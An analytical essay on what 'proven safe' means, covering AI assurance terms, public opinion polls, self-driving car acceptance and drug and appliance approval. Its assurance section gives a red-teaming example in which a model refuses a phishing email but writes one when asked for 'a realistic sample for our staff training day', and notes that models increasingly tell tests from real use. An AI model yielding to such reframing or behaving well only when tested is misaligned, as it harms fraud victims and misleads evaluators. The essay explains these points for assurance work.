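# What the public means by "proven safe" and what AI assurance can establish

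## What "proven" and "safe" mean, and what AI assurance is

AI assurance is the work of producing, checking and communicating evidence that an AI system has a stated property, such as refusing to help with fraud or giving the same answer to a medical question regardless of who asks. Developers do much of this work on their own models, and government institutes, academics and paid auditors do some of it. The result is an assurance claim, a statement to people who did not run the tests and in most cases could not have run them.

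When polled, many of those people say companies should hold advanced AI back until it is "proven safe". Both words have several ordinary meanings, so a developer can use them correctly in one sense while most of the audience understands them in another.

### Four meanings of "safe"

In the strictest sense, a thing is safe if it cannot do harm. Someone who asks whether a wild berry is safe to eat means roughly this. Very few manufactured products would meet this standard.

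Engineers use "safe" in a weaker sense, to mean that a thing's risk is low enough to tolerate. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose technical standards are used across the world, publish it for the committees that draft safety standards. Risk here combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, and the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context, given its current values. For example, people die falling off ladders every year, and shops still sell them. The tolerable level changes as values and what is affordable change. A car without seat belts was safe enough for most buyers in 1950 but would not be now.

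A third meaning of "safe" is that the benefits exceed the risks. Surgeons talk this way about operations, and drug approval rests on a similar comparison. An earlier edition of the guide came close to this meaning when it called safety "a balance between freedom from risks of harm and other demands" on a product (ISO/IEC, 1990). The 2014 edition makes this balancing part of deciding what risk is tolerable, with cost and fitness for purpose among the factors. This meaning therefore overlaps with tolerable risk, but the two differ when the benefits are very large, since a patient with a fatal disease may sensibly accept a risk that nobody would accept from a headache pill. They also differ when the benefits and risks fall on different people. People who enjoy using a chatbot, for example, are usually not the ones who receive the fraudulent emails it wrote.

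Finally, "safe" can mean that a product conforms to a standard. An electric kettle with the right mark on its base is safe in this sense. ISO/IEC advise committees to write requirements in terms of performance that someone can verify, such as a maximum stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. A machine that meets this requirement has adequate brakes, but it may still tip over on a slope if the committee did not consider that hazard.

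Guide 51 also says that the general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It calls this a misunderstanding and says the word properly means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. That is a little high-handed, since the public's meaning is perfectly good English and the committees narrowed it. But the guide's advice is sensible. Drafters should avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add no information, because readers will probably take them as a promise of freedom from risk. Wherever possible, drafters should name the objective instead, and write "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" or "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025, so the advice is still in force.

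*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Unlike Guide 51's definition, this one mentions probability but not severity. Taken literally, it counts a model as safe if it has a one-in-a-million chance of helping somebody start an epidemic, and as unsafe if it causes some trivial harm every day. The report's glossary defines risk as probability and severity together, so the definition of safety is presumably meant to cover both. It also doesn't specify how unlikely harm must be. Custom and regulation have settled that for ladders, but no society has settled it for general-purpose AI. The thresholds that exist are mostly the developers' own. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated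 documents describing how they plan to manage risk as their models grow more capable, and most such measures were voluntary.

Safety also needs to be distinguished from security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), proposes that Chinese engineers stop using one word, *anquan*, for both. Zhao takes a rough rule from the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. A failure in either can undermine the other. In Zhao's example, a carmaker argues that its automated vehicle has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario identified, and then an attacker gets past the check on software updates and alters how the car perceives the road. This security weakness defeats the safety argument. Chatbots blur the line further, because a fraudster who tricks a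 model into writing a scam attacks the model's protections but harms someone else.

### Four meanings of "proven"

A mathematical proof deduces a statement from assumptions and covers every case, including those nobody will ever try. Euclid showed that there is no largest prime number, so no search will find one. A programmer can likewise prove that a sorting routine returns every possible list in the right order. The certainty extends only to what the theorem states, so an overheating computer can still garble the list without making the theorem false.

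Statistical proof concerns rates, and it comes with a stated margin of error. Suppose an inspector draws 1,000 smoke alarms at random from a very large batch and finds 12 that do not work. The inspector can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that between about 0.6 and 2.1 per cent of the batch is faulty. This result does not establish whether the alarm in a particular hallway works, and it does not apply to alarms from another factory. It also depends on random sampling. If the inspector had taken the 1,000 alarms nearest the door, they might not have represented the whole batch, and the margin of error would not account for that.

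In law, to prove something is to satisfy an authorised decision-maker that the evidence reaches a threshold, which depends on what is at stake. In common-law countries, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim ordinarily has to be shown only to be more likely true than not. A defendant can therefore be acquitted and then lose a civil suit over the same act on much the same evidence. Proof in this sense settles what people may do next, even though considerable doubt about the facts may remain.

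The last meaning, as in "tried and proven", is that people have used something for a long time without trouble. This is probably the most common everyday meaning, and it is often reasonable. But ISO/IEC caution that a clean incident history, a small number of accidents or a low severity of injury does not necessarily imply a low risk. Perhaps few people have used the product, or the bad outcome is rare and has not happened yet, or it has happened and nobody connected it to the product. Developers of general-purpose AI also replace their models within months, and adjust the instructions and filters around them in between. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore partly a record of a product that is no longer available.

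"Proven" and "safe" each have four meanings, so "proven safe" can be read in sixteen ways. The strongest reading is that someone has proved mathematically that no harm is possible, which nobody can do for a kettle, let alone a chatbot. A much weaker reading is that a sample of the product passed the tests in a standard, as kettles routinely do.

### The vocabulary of assurance

The current international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A note adds that assurance is by definition about a claim. In AI, people more often use the word for the activity that supplies those grounds. Zhao, for instance, counts testing, audit, certification, argument and communicating the outcome as assurance. On either usage, calling a model "assured" makes sense only if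 the claim is stated. The inspection card in a lift is a good example of this. An inspector checks the lift, and the card gives a load limit and a date.

The standard only defines terms and concepts. ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly exclude methods for measuring or demonstrating any particular property. They also exclude vocabulary for assuring a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, which fairly describes how most people encounter a chatbot.

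A general-purpose model is an AI model that can be put to many uses its developer did not list in advance. The same model may draft a speech and repair a spreadsheet. This breadth is the main reason that methods from other industries transfer badly. The procedure in Guide 51 starts by identifying the likely users, the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then goes through each hazard in turn. A committee can more or less finish that list for a ladder, but a general-purpose model responds to anything a person can type, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

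To understand the remaining terms, suppose a developer wants to keep its model from writing phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords.

An evaluation is a planned set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer might send the model 1,000 requests for phishing emails and count the refusals. A fixed, standardised set of test tasks for comparing models is usually called a benchmark.

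Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for ways to make the system fail. A red-teamer does not work through a fixed list. She might spend a week on the model and find that it refuses to write a phishing email but will write one when asked for "a realistic sample for our staff training day".

A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add a filter that blocks suspicious drafts, or monitor accounts that send thousands of similar requests. Developers sometimes add safeguards because test results have not reassured them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models would give such help, or that they were safe.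 ISO/IEC generally rank added guards below designing the hazard out, because experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people get round them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A bank might argue that it can let an AI model answer customers' questions because the model has no access to accounts, cannot send email, and passes every reply through a filter that the bank has tested. The argument applies only to that bank and that use. If the bank later lets the model send email, one of those reasons is no longer true, and the bank has to make the case again.

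Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the example, it is the risk that the model will still write phishing emails for someone who asks in a way that neither the filter nor the red-teamer anticipated. According to ISO/IEC, all products carry some residual risk, and "safe" means that this risk is tolerable.

### From a property to a belief

A safety claim passes through five stages: a property that somebody cares about, a test meant to detect it, a result, a published claim, and the belief that a reader forms from the claim. Meaning can be lost at each step, as the phishing example shows with invented numbers.

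The property is that the model will not help anyone defraud people by email. The test consists of 1,000 requests, all in English, each asking outright in a single message. Real fraudsters write in other languages, disguise their purpose and keep the conversation going, so the test covers less than the property. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and when they do, good behaviour on the test may not carry over.

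The model refused 990 times out of 1,000, but that figure depends on what counted as a refusal. If the developer used a program that looks for an apology in the first line, a reply that apologises and then supplies a usable draft was counted as a refusal. The figure also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the filters it had at the time.

Then the company's press office writes, "Testing proves our assistant is safe from misuse by scammers." This leaves out the ten failures, the language, the single-message format and the version. Even an accurate "99 per cent" would need explaining. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a fraudster who tried 100 different wordings would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one usable email. Zhao argues that the question to ask in AI assurance is which claim someone is making, within which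 system boundary, against which class of risk and on what evidence. The press office names a class of risk but says almost nothing about the boundary or the evidence.

Finally, readers interpret the press release. One concludes that this assistant cannot be used to cheat her. Another remembers only that tests proved it safe, and takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which is how ISO/IEC say the general public understands the word. His belief now extends to bad medical advice and leaked conversations, which nobody tested. This can happen without anyone in the sequence lying. Neither reader can learn from the sentence in the press release that the claim rests on a thousand English requests.

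## What the public expects when it asks for proof of safety

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that companies should have to prove AI is safe before they go ahead with it. In the polls described here, pollsters didn't ask respondents what they would accept as proof or what they meant by "safe" in AI. The evidence on both questions is indirect and comes from how people talk about products they know well, from how answers to AI polls shift with the wording, and from experiments on self-driving cars.

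A person who wants AI "proven safe" might mean that it must not hurt anyone. She might mean that it must pass independent tests. Or she might be politely refusing AI by setting a condition she does not expect anyone to meet. The difference matters because a developer can submit to tests but cannot promise that no harm will follow, and can do nothing to satisfy someone who is refusing.

### Ordinary products

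The UK has good survey evidence on what people mean when they call a household product safe. YouGov surveyed 10,037 UK adults online between 14 April and 2 May 2025 for the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *OPSS Product Safety and Consumers* (2025), then held four text-based focus groups with 38 of them. The office regulates most consumer goods except vehicles, medicines and food.

Focus group members described a safe product as one that carries no risk of harm or injury when people follow the manufacturer's instructions. They also expected it to meet safety standards after rigorous testing, and one 61-year-old man defined a safe product only in terms of standards and testing. The group's descriptions therefore combined a result, the absence of risk, with a procedure, testing against standards. All 38 members had previously had a safety problem with a product, compared with 29 per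 cent of the full sample, so they may have been warier than most people.

This definition covers only correct use, so it is narrower than the one ISO/IEC attribute to the public, which is protection from all hazards. Some participants thought a manufacturer could not be responsible for an accident caused by carelessness, though others wanted designs to allow for common mistakes such as plugging in the wrong charger.

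In the main survey, 71 per cent agreed that products sold in the UK are generally safe because regulations ensure it. The figure changes little from year to year. It was 74 per cent in *Consumer attitudes to product safety* (2020), an earlier study for the same regulator published by the UK's business department, BEIS. Between November 2018 and April 2019, the research firm Kantar surveyed about 4,260 consumers for that study and held 12 workshops with 96 people.

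When workshop facilitators explained how the product safety system works, participants were troubled to learn how much it depends on consumers registering their appliances and responding to recalls. They had assumed that the system would protect them without any effort on their part. People Kantar interviewed also assumed that regulators watch the most dangerous products most closely, so they thought a product with a heating element was among the least likely to go wrong.

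People often judge a particular product by their own or other people's experience of it. When YouGov asked people to pick up to three things that most influence their trust that a product is safe, 33 per cent chose previous experience of buying it, 29 per cent online reviews and 24 per cent recommendations from friends or family. Only 19 per cent chose a quality mark or a warranty. Such experience makes a product "proven" in the sense of "tried and proven", and people generally seem to presume that somebody else has done the formal checking.

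### The polls on AI

In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 US adults for Demand Progress, an American advocacy group. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 76 per cent said AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them", 12 per cent said they should not, and 12 per cent were unsure. The question did not define "prove" or "safe", and it mentioned no drawbacks. In the published results it comes right after a question about AI developing weapons or blackmailing users, which may have raised the figure. When another question asked people to choose between more government oversight and faster progress, 54 per cent chose oversight.

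Advocates get even higher numbers by asking about control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that put a series of statements to 1,007 likely US voters. In it, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, so I expect this format to inflate support somewhat. But the concern also appears outside advocacy polling. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, in which eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

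The most detailed poll on the phrase "proven safe" comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Interviewers first described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and said that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

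Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent oppose developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or oppose it permanently. That figure combines two different positions. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30 per cent said "never", which leaves about 34 per cent who would wait for proof. For "expert-level" AI, meaning systems about as good as skilled professionals, 17 per cent said never and 40 per cent would wait. So nearly half of those who would block the development of superhuman AI today, and three in ten of those who would block expert-level AI, say that no proof would change their minds.

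It is also unclear what the people who would wait are waiting for. The institute describes their position in one place as waiting until the technology is "proven safe and controllable" and in another as waiting for scientific agreement that it is. Bryson Gillette describe it as waiting for confirmation that the technology can be controlled and made safe. Scientists might agree that a system is safe enough on evidence that falls well short of proof. (A separate question produced a second 64 per cent, for an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. The two figures are easy to confuse.)

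Ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the caution. When Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what current AI can do, 72 per cent of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers.

The same poll found 73 per cent support for slow, heavily regulated development, and about as much for regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Many people are mistaken about what drug approval promises. Respondents rated each approach separately, and "regulation like software" came third overall, ahead of the immediate pause, and first among men and daily AI users. If nearly three-quarters backed the drug model and at least 64 per cent backed the software model, more than a third of the sample must have backed both, although most software goes on sale without any regulator testing it. I doubt that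 these respondents had a particular approval process in mind. They probably meant something closer to "regulate it properly, as you do other things".

A sponsor with a cause can choose wording that suits it, so it helps that a university poll found similar views. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). It found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 per cent opposed it (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the question stated a drawback, the result is better evidence of a settled preference than a simple yes to "prove it".

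Quinnipiac also offered four options on the pace of development. Forty-seven per cent chose slowing down, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", even though this is a weaker condition than proof, since an evaluation can find that a system is unsafe. The questions and dates differ too much to subtract one poll's results from another's, but many of those who say yes to "prove it first" would probably accept a slower pace with outside checks.

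The public would not settle for AI companies' own checks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. In another Gallup survey, 72 per cent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

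Most British consumers think regulation already makes the products in shops safe. By contrast, about half of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. These findings come from different countries, but people who demand that AI be "proven safe" may often be asking for the protection they believe they already have with other products.

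### How much safer than a human driver?

Self-driving cars are a useful test case because researchers have asked people to put a number on "safe enough". Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies in the United States. In the first, 1,745 people used a slider to set the minimum safety they would require before accepting a ride. Zero meant as many accidents as the average human driver has, and 100 meant no accidents. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for a ride-sharing company.

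Only 11 per cent of people surveyed would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues contrast this with an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing such cars on the road early would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

One of two proposed mechanisms behind the public's demand for very safe self-driving cars is the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above average. When respondents estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do, the median answer was 66 per cent. Those who rated themselves higher also demanded a safer car. This makes sense because a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than her own driving to someone who believes she is much safer than average.

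Most drivers may really be safer than average, because a minority of drunk and reckless drivers can push up the average accident rate. Only half can be safer than the median driver, however, so the second study, with 896 people, asked respondents to rank themselves among all drivers. The median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers.

The other mechanism is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. In the third study, 1,925 online workers on average required a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a self-driving car safer than 79 per cent.

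Shariff and colleagues also tested the first mechanism in that study. They told half the participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. These participants rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the others did and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. I take this as fairly strong evidence that inflated self-regard is not the main cause of the high standard for machines, even though the two are correlated. The remaining mechanism, algorithm aversion, mostly describes the gap without explaining it.

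In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) showed 499 people in China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. One group answered about human-driven vehicles and another about self-driving ones. No one was asked how many times safer a car should be, but comparing the two groups' answers showed that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe for the same share of people to accept the risk.

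Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. They then told students in both countries that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students found its risks less acceptable than those of a taxi with a human driver. Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference, but greater fear did not. The researchers measured trust without manipulating it, so people who rejected the risk may have reported less trust as a result. If the trust explanation is right, though, better safety figures will help only as far as people believe them.

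The Korean and Chinese data also show why the standards people state should be interpreted cautiously. Half the Korean sample would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from *human-driven* vehicles. The actual rate was more than eight times that, and in China it was about 90 times the level that half the Chinese sample would accept. People in both countries travel by road anyway, partly because they have little choice. Survey answers about acceptable risk are probably closer to what people would like than to what they will tolerate. The samples were also unrepresentative, and many people struggle to judge very small probabilities.

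British results show a similar pattern. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 3.7 per cent of respondents would use a self-driving vehicle that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The figure was 36.8 per cent if the vehicle was equally safe, 56.5 per cent if it was slightly safer, and about three in four if it was much safer.

Even a firm numerical safety threshold would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has no equivalent of the average driver. Countries count their road deaths, so "five times as safe" has a definite meaning for a car. A chatbot that drafts contracts, comforts lonely people and answers medical questions would need a different human comparison for each task, and for most of these tasks nobody has counted the harm that humans do.

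### Result, procedure or refusal

Few people seem to insist on no harm at all when they consider a concrete case. *A survey of UK public attitudes*, which asked 4,860 people about self-driving vehicles, found that a majority expected there would always be casualties on the roads. But the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), which held six workshops in England and Scotland on the legal requirement that automated vehicles match a "careful and competent" driver, found that participants who considered particular road incidents tended to assume such a driver would have avoided them. People may well accept some harm overall and still regard each accident as a failure.

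The household meaning of "no harm" also fits AI badly because it assumes correct use. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. A model could be harmless to everyone who follows the instructions and still be misused in the way that concerns the larger group.

The evidence for the procedural reading is stronger. It includes support for independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll and for independent testing in Gallup's. Participants in the UK workshops put most trust in independent certification and audits, and in data on real-world safety outcomes. They explicitly distrusted information directly from manufacturers. They wanted the data to be public even though they might not look at all of it, and they expected regulators to keep checking after the vehicles were on the road.

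People want testing because they expect it to ensure that a product won't harm them. The focus groups on product safety defined "safe" as both the absence of harm and rigorous testing, and showed no sense that a product could pass rigorous tests and still cause harm. Someone who assumes that the system protects her without her input will probably hear "it passed independent tests" as "it will not hurt you". A developer whose model passes has done what she asked for, but she is still more confident that the model is harmless than the tests justify.

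A substantial minority of Americans, between 17 and 30 per cent depending on how capable the AI was, said "never" when Bryson Gillette offered that answer. Demand Progress did not offer it, so opponents of AI had little reason not to say yes to "prove it first". The 76 per cent therefore includes an unknown number of people whom no evidence would satisfy.

It is harder to tell how many of those who chose "not until it is proven safe" are also refusing. One way to check is to see whether they relent when the evidence improves, as many people do with self-driving cars. In their last experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent told 120 young Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. The participants accepted its risks as readily as another group had accepted those of an ordinary taxi, although they were still more afraid of it. For AI, pollsters could describe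 specific evidence, such as a year of independent testing with the failures listed, and ask who would then let development go ahead.

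## How drugs and appliances come to be called safe

Nearly three-quarters of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. According to its *Goals Are To Maximize Benefit, Minimize Risk*, "safety does not mean zero risk", and a safe medical product is one whose risks are reasonable given the expected benefit and the available alternatives. An electric kettle, by contrast, is called safe because it conforms to a standard. Both claims are weaker than "it will not hurt you", but they rest on substantial evidence. Most of the conditions that make this evidence informative are absent or weaker for a general-purpose model.

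### How a drug wins approval

A company applies to sell one substance, at stated doses, for a stated condition. According to FDA's *Step 5*, a guide for patients, the company generally needs the agency's approval before it later changes the formulation, label or dosage strength. FDA inspectors visit factories, sometimes unannounced, and the agency can shut one that falls below minimum standards. A patient can therefore reasonably assume that her tablet is the drug that researchers tested.

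A drug's approval covers only its stated use. Approval to treat migraine in adults is not evidence that the drug is safe for children or works against epilepsy. American doctors may still prescribe it for those uses, but the company may not advertise it for them.

As FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains, the company tests the drug and the agency reviews the results. Small trials come first, to find a tolerable dose and the common side effects. The pivotal trials come next and carry the most weight in the decision. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The patients have the condition the drug is meant to treat, which is a large part of why the results apply to later patients, but the match is imperfect. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*,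 points out that trial populations are relatively homogeneous, and that some trials begin with a "run-in" period, which can exclude people who tolerate the drug badly.

The pivotal trials that support a drug's approval are probably smaller and shorter than most people imagine. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined the trials behind new drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017. The median trial had 467 patients and lasted 24 weeks, and the median number of patients who received the new treatment was 279. Fewer than half of the approved uses had even one trial of six months or more, although patients may take a blood-pressure drug for 30 years. Trials of this size reveal common side effects but will probably miss one that affects one patient in 10,000. The FDA also reviews safety data from a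 drug's other trials, which cover more people than the pivotal trials alone.

The FDA long expected at least two pivotal trials, because one good result may be luck. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly favour it about 250 times in 10,000 at the usual statistical threshold. Two independent trials will both do so only about 6 times in 10,000, since the chances multiply. Prasad and Makary (2026) give these figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, where, as senior FDA officials, they nevertheless announced that the agency would require only one trial by default. They argued that regulators can now also draw on knowledge of how a drug works, and that a second trial does not make up for a bad design.

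In practice, the FDA had already come to rely less on having two trials. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of approved uses with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81 per cent in 1995–1997 to 53 per cent in 2015–2017. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) that 69 per cent of new drugs approved in 2024 were supported by a single trial. This shift mostly concerned drugs for serious diseases. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, told the Associated Press (*FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals*, 2026) that the new one-trial default would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, because the agency already accepted one trial for cancers and rare diseases.

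It is unclear whether the new default stands. Makary has since left, and BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reports that the acting commissioner has promised to return to conventional ways of announcing policy. So people who want AI regulated "like medicines" are pointing to a standard that has been changing for decades and is still disputed.

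FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists review the data and judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks for the proposed use. A drug with severe side effects can be approved if the disease is serious enough. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agency does not require a benefit of any particular size or a comparison with the best existing treatment.

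The agency also approves the label, which sets out who should take the drug, how to use it and what side effects to expect. The label is in effect the full safety claim, and the word "approved" alone leaves out most of what a doctor needs to know.

### What regulators learn after approval

The FDA says it is "impossible" to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval. It therefore collects reports of harm after a product goes on sale, which is called post-market surveillance, and can issue warnings or recalls. Companies must pass on the reports they receive, and doctors and patients can file their own through MedWatch. The agency also searches large databases of health records and insurance claims for problems that nobody has reported. When a serious new risk appears, FDA staff reassess whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients described on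 the label.

Judgments about a drug's safety change fairly often after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 32 per cent had a later safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label), 59 safety communications to doctors or the public, and three withdrawals. Fricker, writing for the cancer news site ecancer, gives the median time to a drug's first event as 4.2 years.

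Three withdrawals out of 222 is about 1.4 per cent, so regulators seldom concluded that they should never have approved a drug. Usually they learned something that changed who should take it or what doctors should watch for. Withdrawal rates vary between countries and periods. Lexchin found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2 per cent, later left the market, after a median of about three and a half years. Half of them had received no serious safety warning beforehand.

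Some of these drugs would have seemed "tried and proven" to anyone taking them. The painkiller rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada in 2003 and left the market the next year because of its effects on the heart and circulation. Synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, had been on sale for 21 years when it was withdrawn over a risk of cancer.

Drugs approved on thinner evidence need more correction later, though how much more depends on what one counts. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that should predict a benefit to patients. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025 the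 FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them (69 per cent), at a median of 2.2 years after approval.

That is more than twice Downing's figure, but Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which 33 of the drugs received. Only six gained a boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. So at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 per cent, met roughly the definition that Downing and colleagues used. Mooghali's study also had a shorter follow-up and no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval.

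The number of safety problems found also depends on how hard anyone looks. The FDA took safety actions on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. These studies may have uncovered harms that would otherwise have been missed, or the FDA may have required them for drugs it already had doubts about. Either way, a drug with many corrections isn't necessarily less safe than one with few, since the first may have been monitored well and the second not checked at all.

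Later evidence can also cast doubt on a drug's benefit. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Wang and colleagues recount that a later trial found no meaningful reduction in premature births, and the agency withdrew approval in 2023. Women who took the drug during those 12 years were exposed to its risks, probably without the intended benefit.

Companies also don't necessarily retest a drug for the use that was first approved. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for new clinical studies. Companies later ran 600 further trials of these drugs, but only 12 per cent tested solely the first approved use, and most looked for new uses.

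### What people think approval means

In 2019 FDA researchers published a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,744 US adults. *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that more than half knew that the agency approves a prescription drug when its benefits outweigh its risks. Only 25.1 per cent understood that an approved drug will not necessarily help most people who use it, so at least roughly a quarter of the sample knew the rule but missed this consequence. The survey also found that 17.5 per cent thought an approved drug would cure the condition.

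The survey also found that 42.9 per cent could not correctly say that approved prescription drugs may cause harm. That group may include people who did not know either way, so the figure does not show how many believe approved drugs are harmless. The researchers worried that this gap in knowledge could weaken surveillance, since patients who do not expect a drug to cause harm are less likely to report harm when it occurs.

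People also credit the FDA with checks it does not make. In the same survey, 69.3 per cent thought the agency approves all over-the-counter drugs, and a quarter thought it approves dietary supplements. Pharmacists know more, but many still misunderstand what approval means. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports that 91 per cent of responding pharmacists knew that a drug's benefits must typically outweigh its harms for approval, but only 58 per cent knew that approval does not mean a drug is proven as effective as other approved drugs. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists approached took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

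Official wording may contribute to the confusion. The FDA tells consumers that companies submit test results "to prove the drug is safe and effective". This is correct if "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the known risks, a test mentioned just before on the same page. But a reader who takes "prove" and "safe" in their everyday senses could easily expect more. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found in a randomised trial that a short explanation can correct some of these beliefs.

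If many Americans misread a form of approval that has existed for decades, they would probably misread the approval of an AI model too. Some of the people asking for drug-style regulation may want a guarantee that drug regulators do not give.

### How a kettle gets its marks

An appliance standard starts with hazards, which for a kettle include electric shock, fire, burns from the casing, and scalds if it tips over. The international standard for household appliances, IEC 60335, turns each hazard into a requirement that a laboratory can check. A tester pushes a jointed, finger-sized probe into the openings to see whether it reaches a live part. She runs the kettle at slightly more than its rated power and measures how hot the handle and cord become. She also checks whether damp makes current leak to the outside.

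Then she tests how it behaves when it is faulty or used carelessly. She may switch the kettle on empty, or disable the control that normally limits its temperature, and check that it does not emit flames or expose live parts. These tests go further than the definition YouGov's focus groups gave, which covered only correct use.

The standard generally calls for these tests on a single appliance. One kettle is enough because the next ten thousand have the same design and materials, and because engineers understand how heat, water and electricity damage a kettle. On the production line, quicker checks of the insulation and earth connection can catch badly assembled units.

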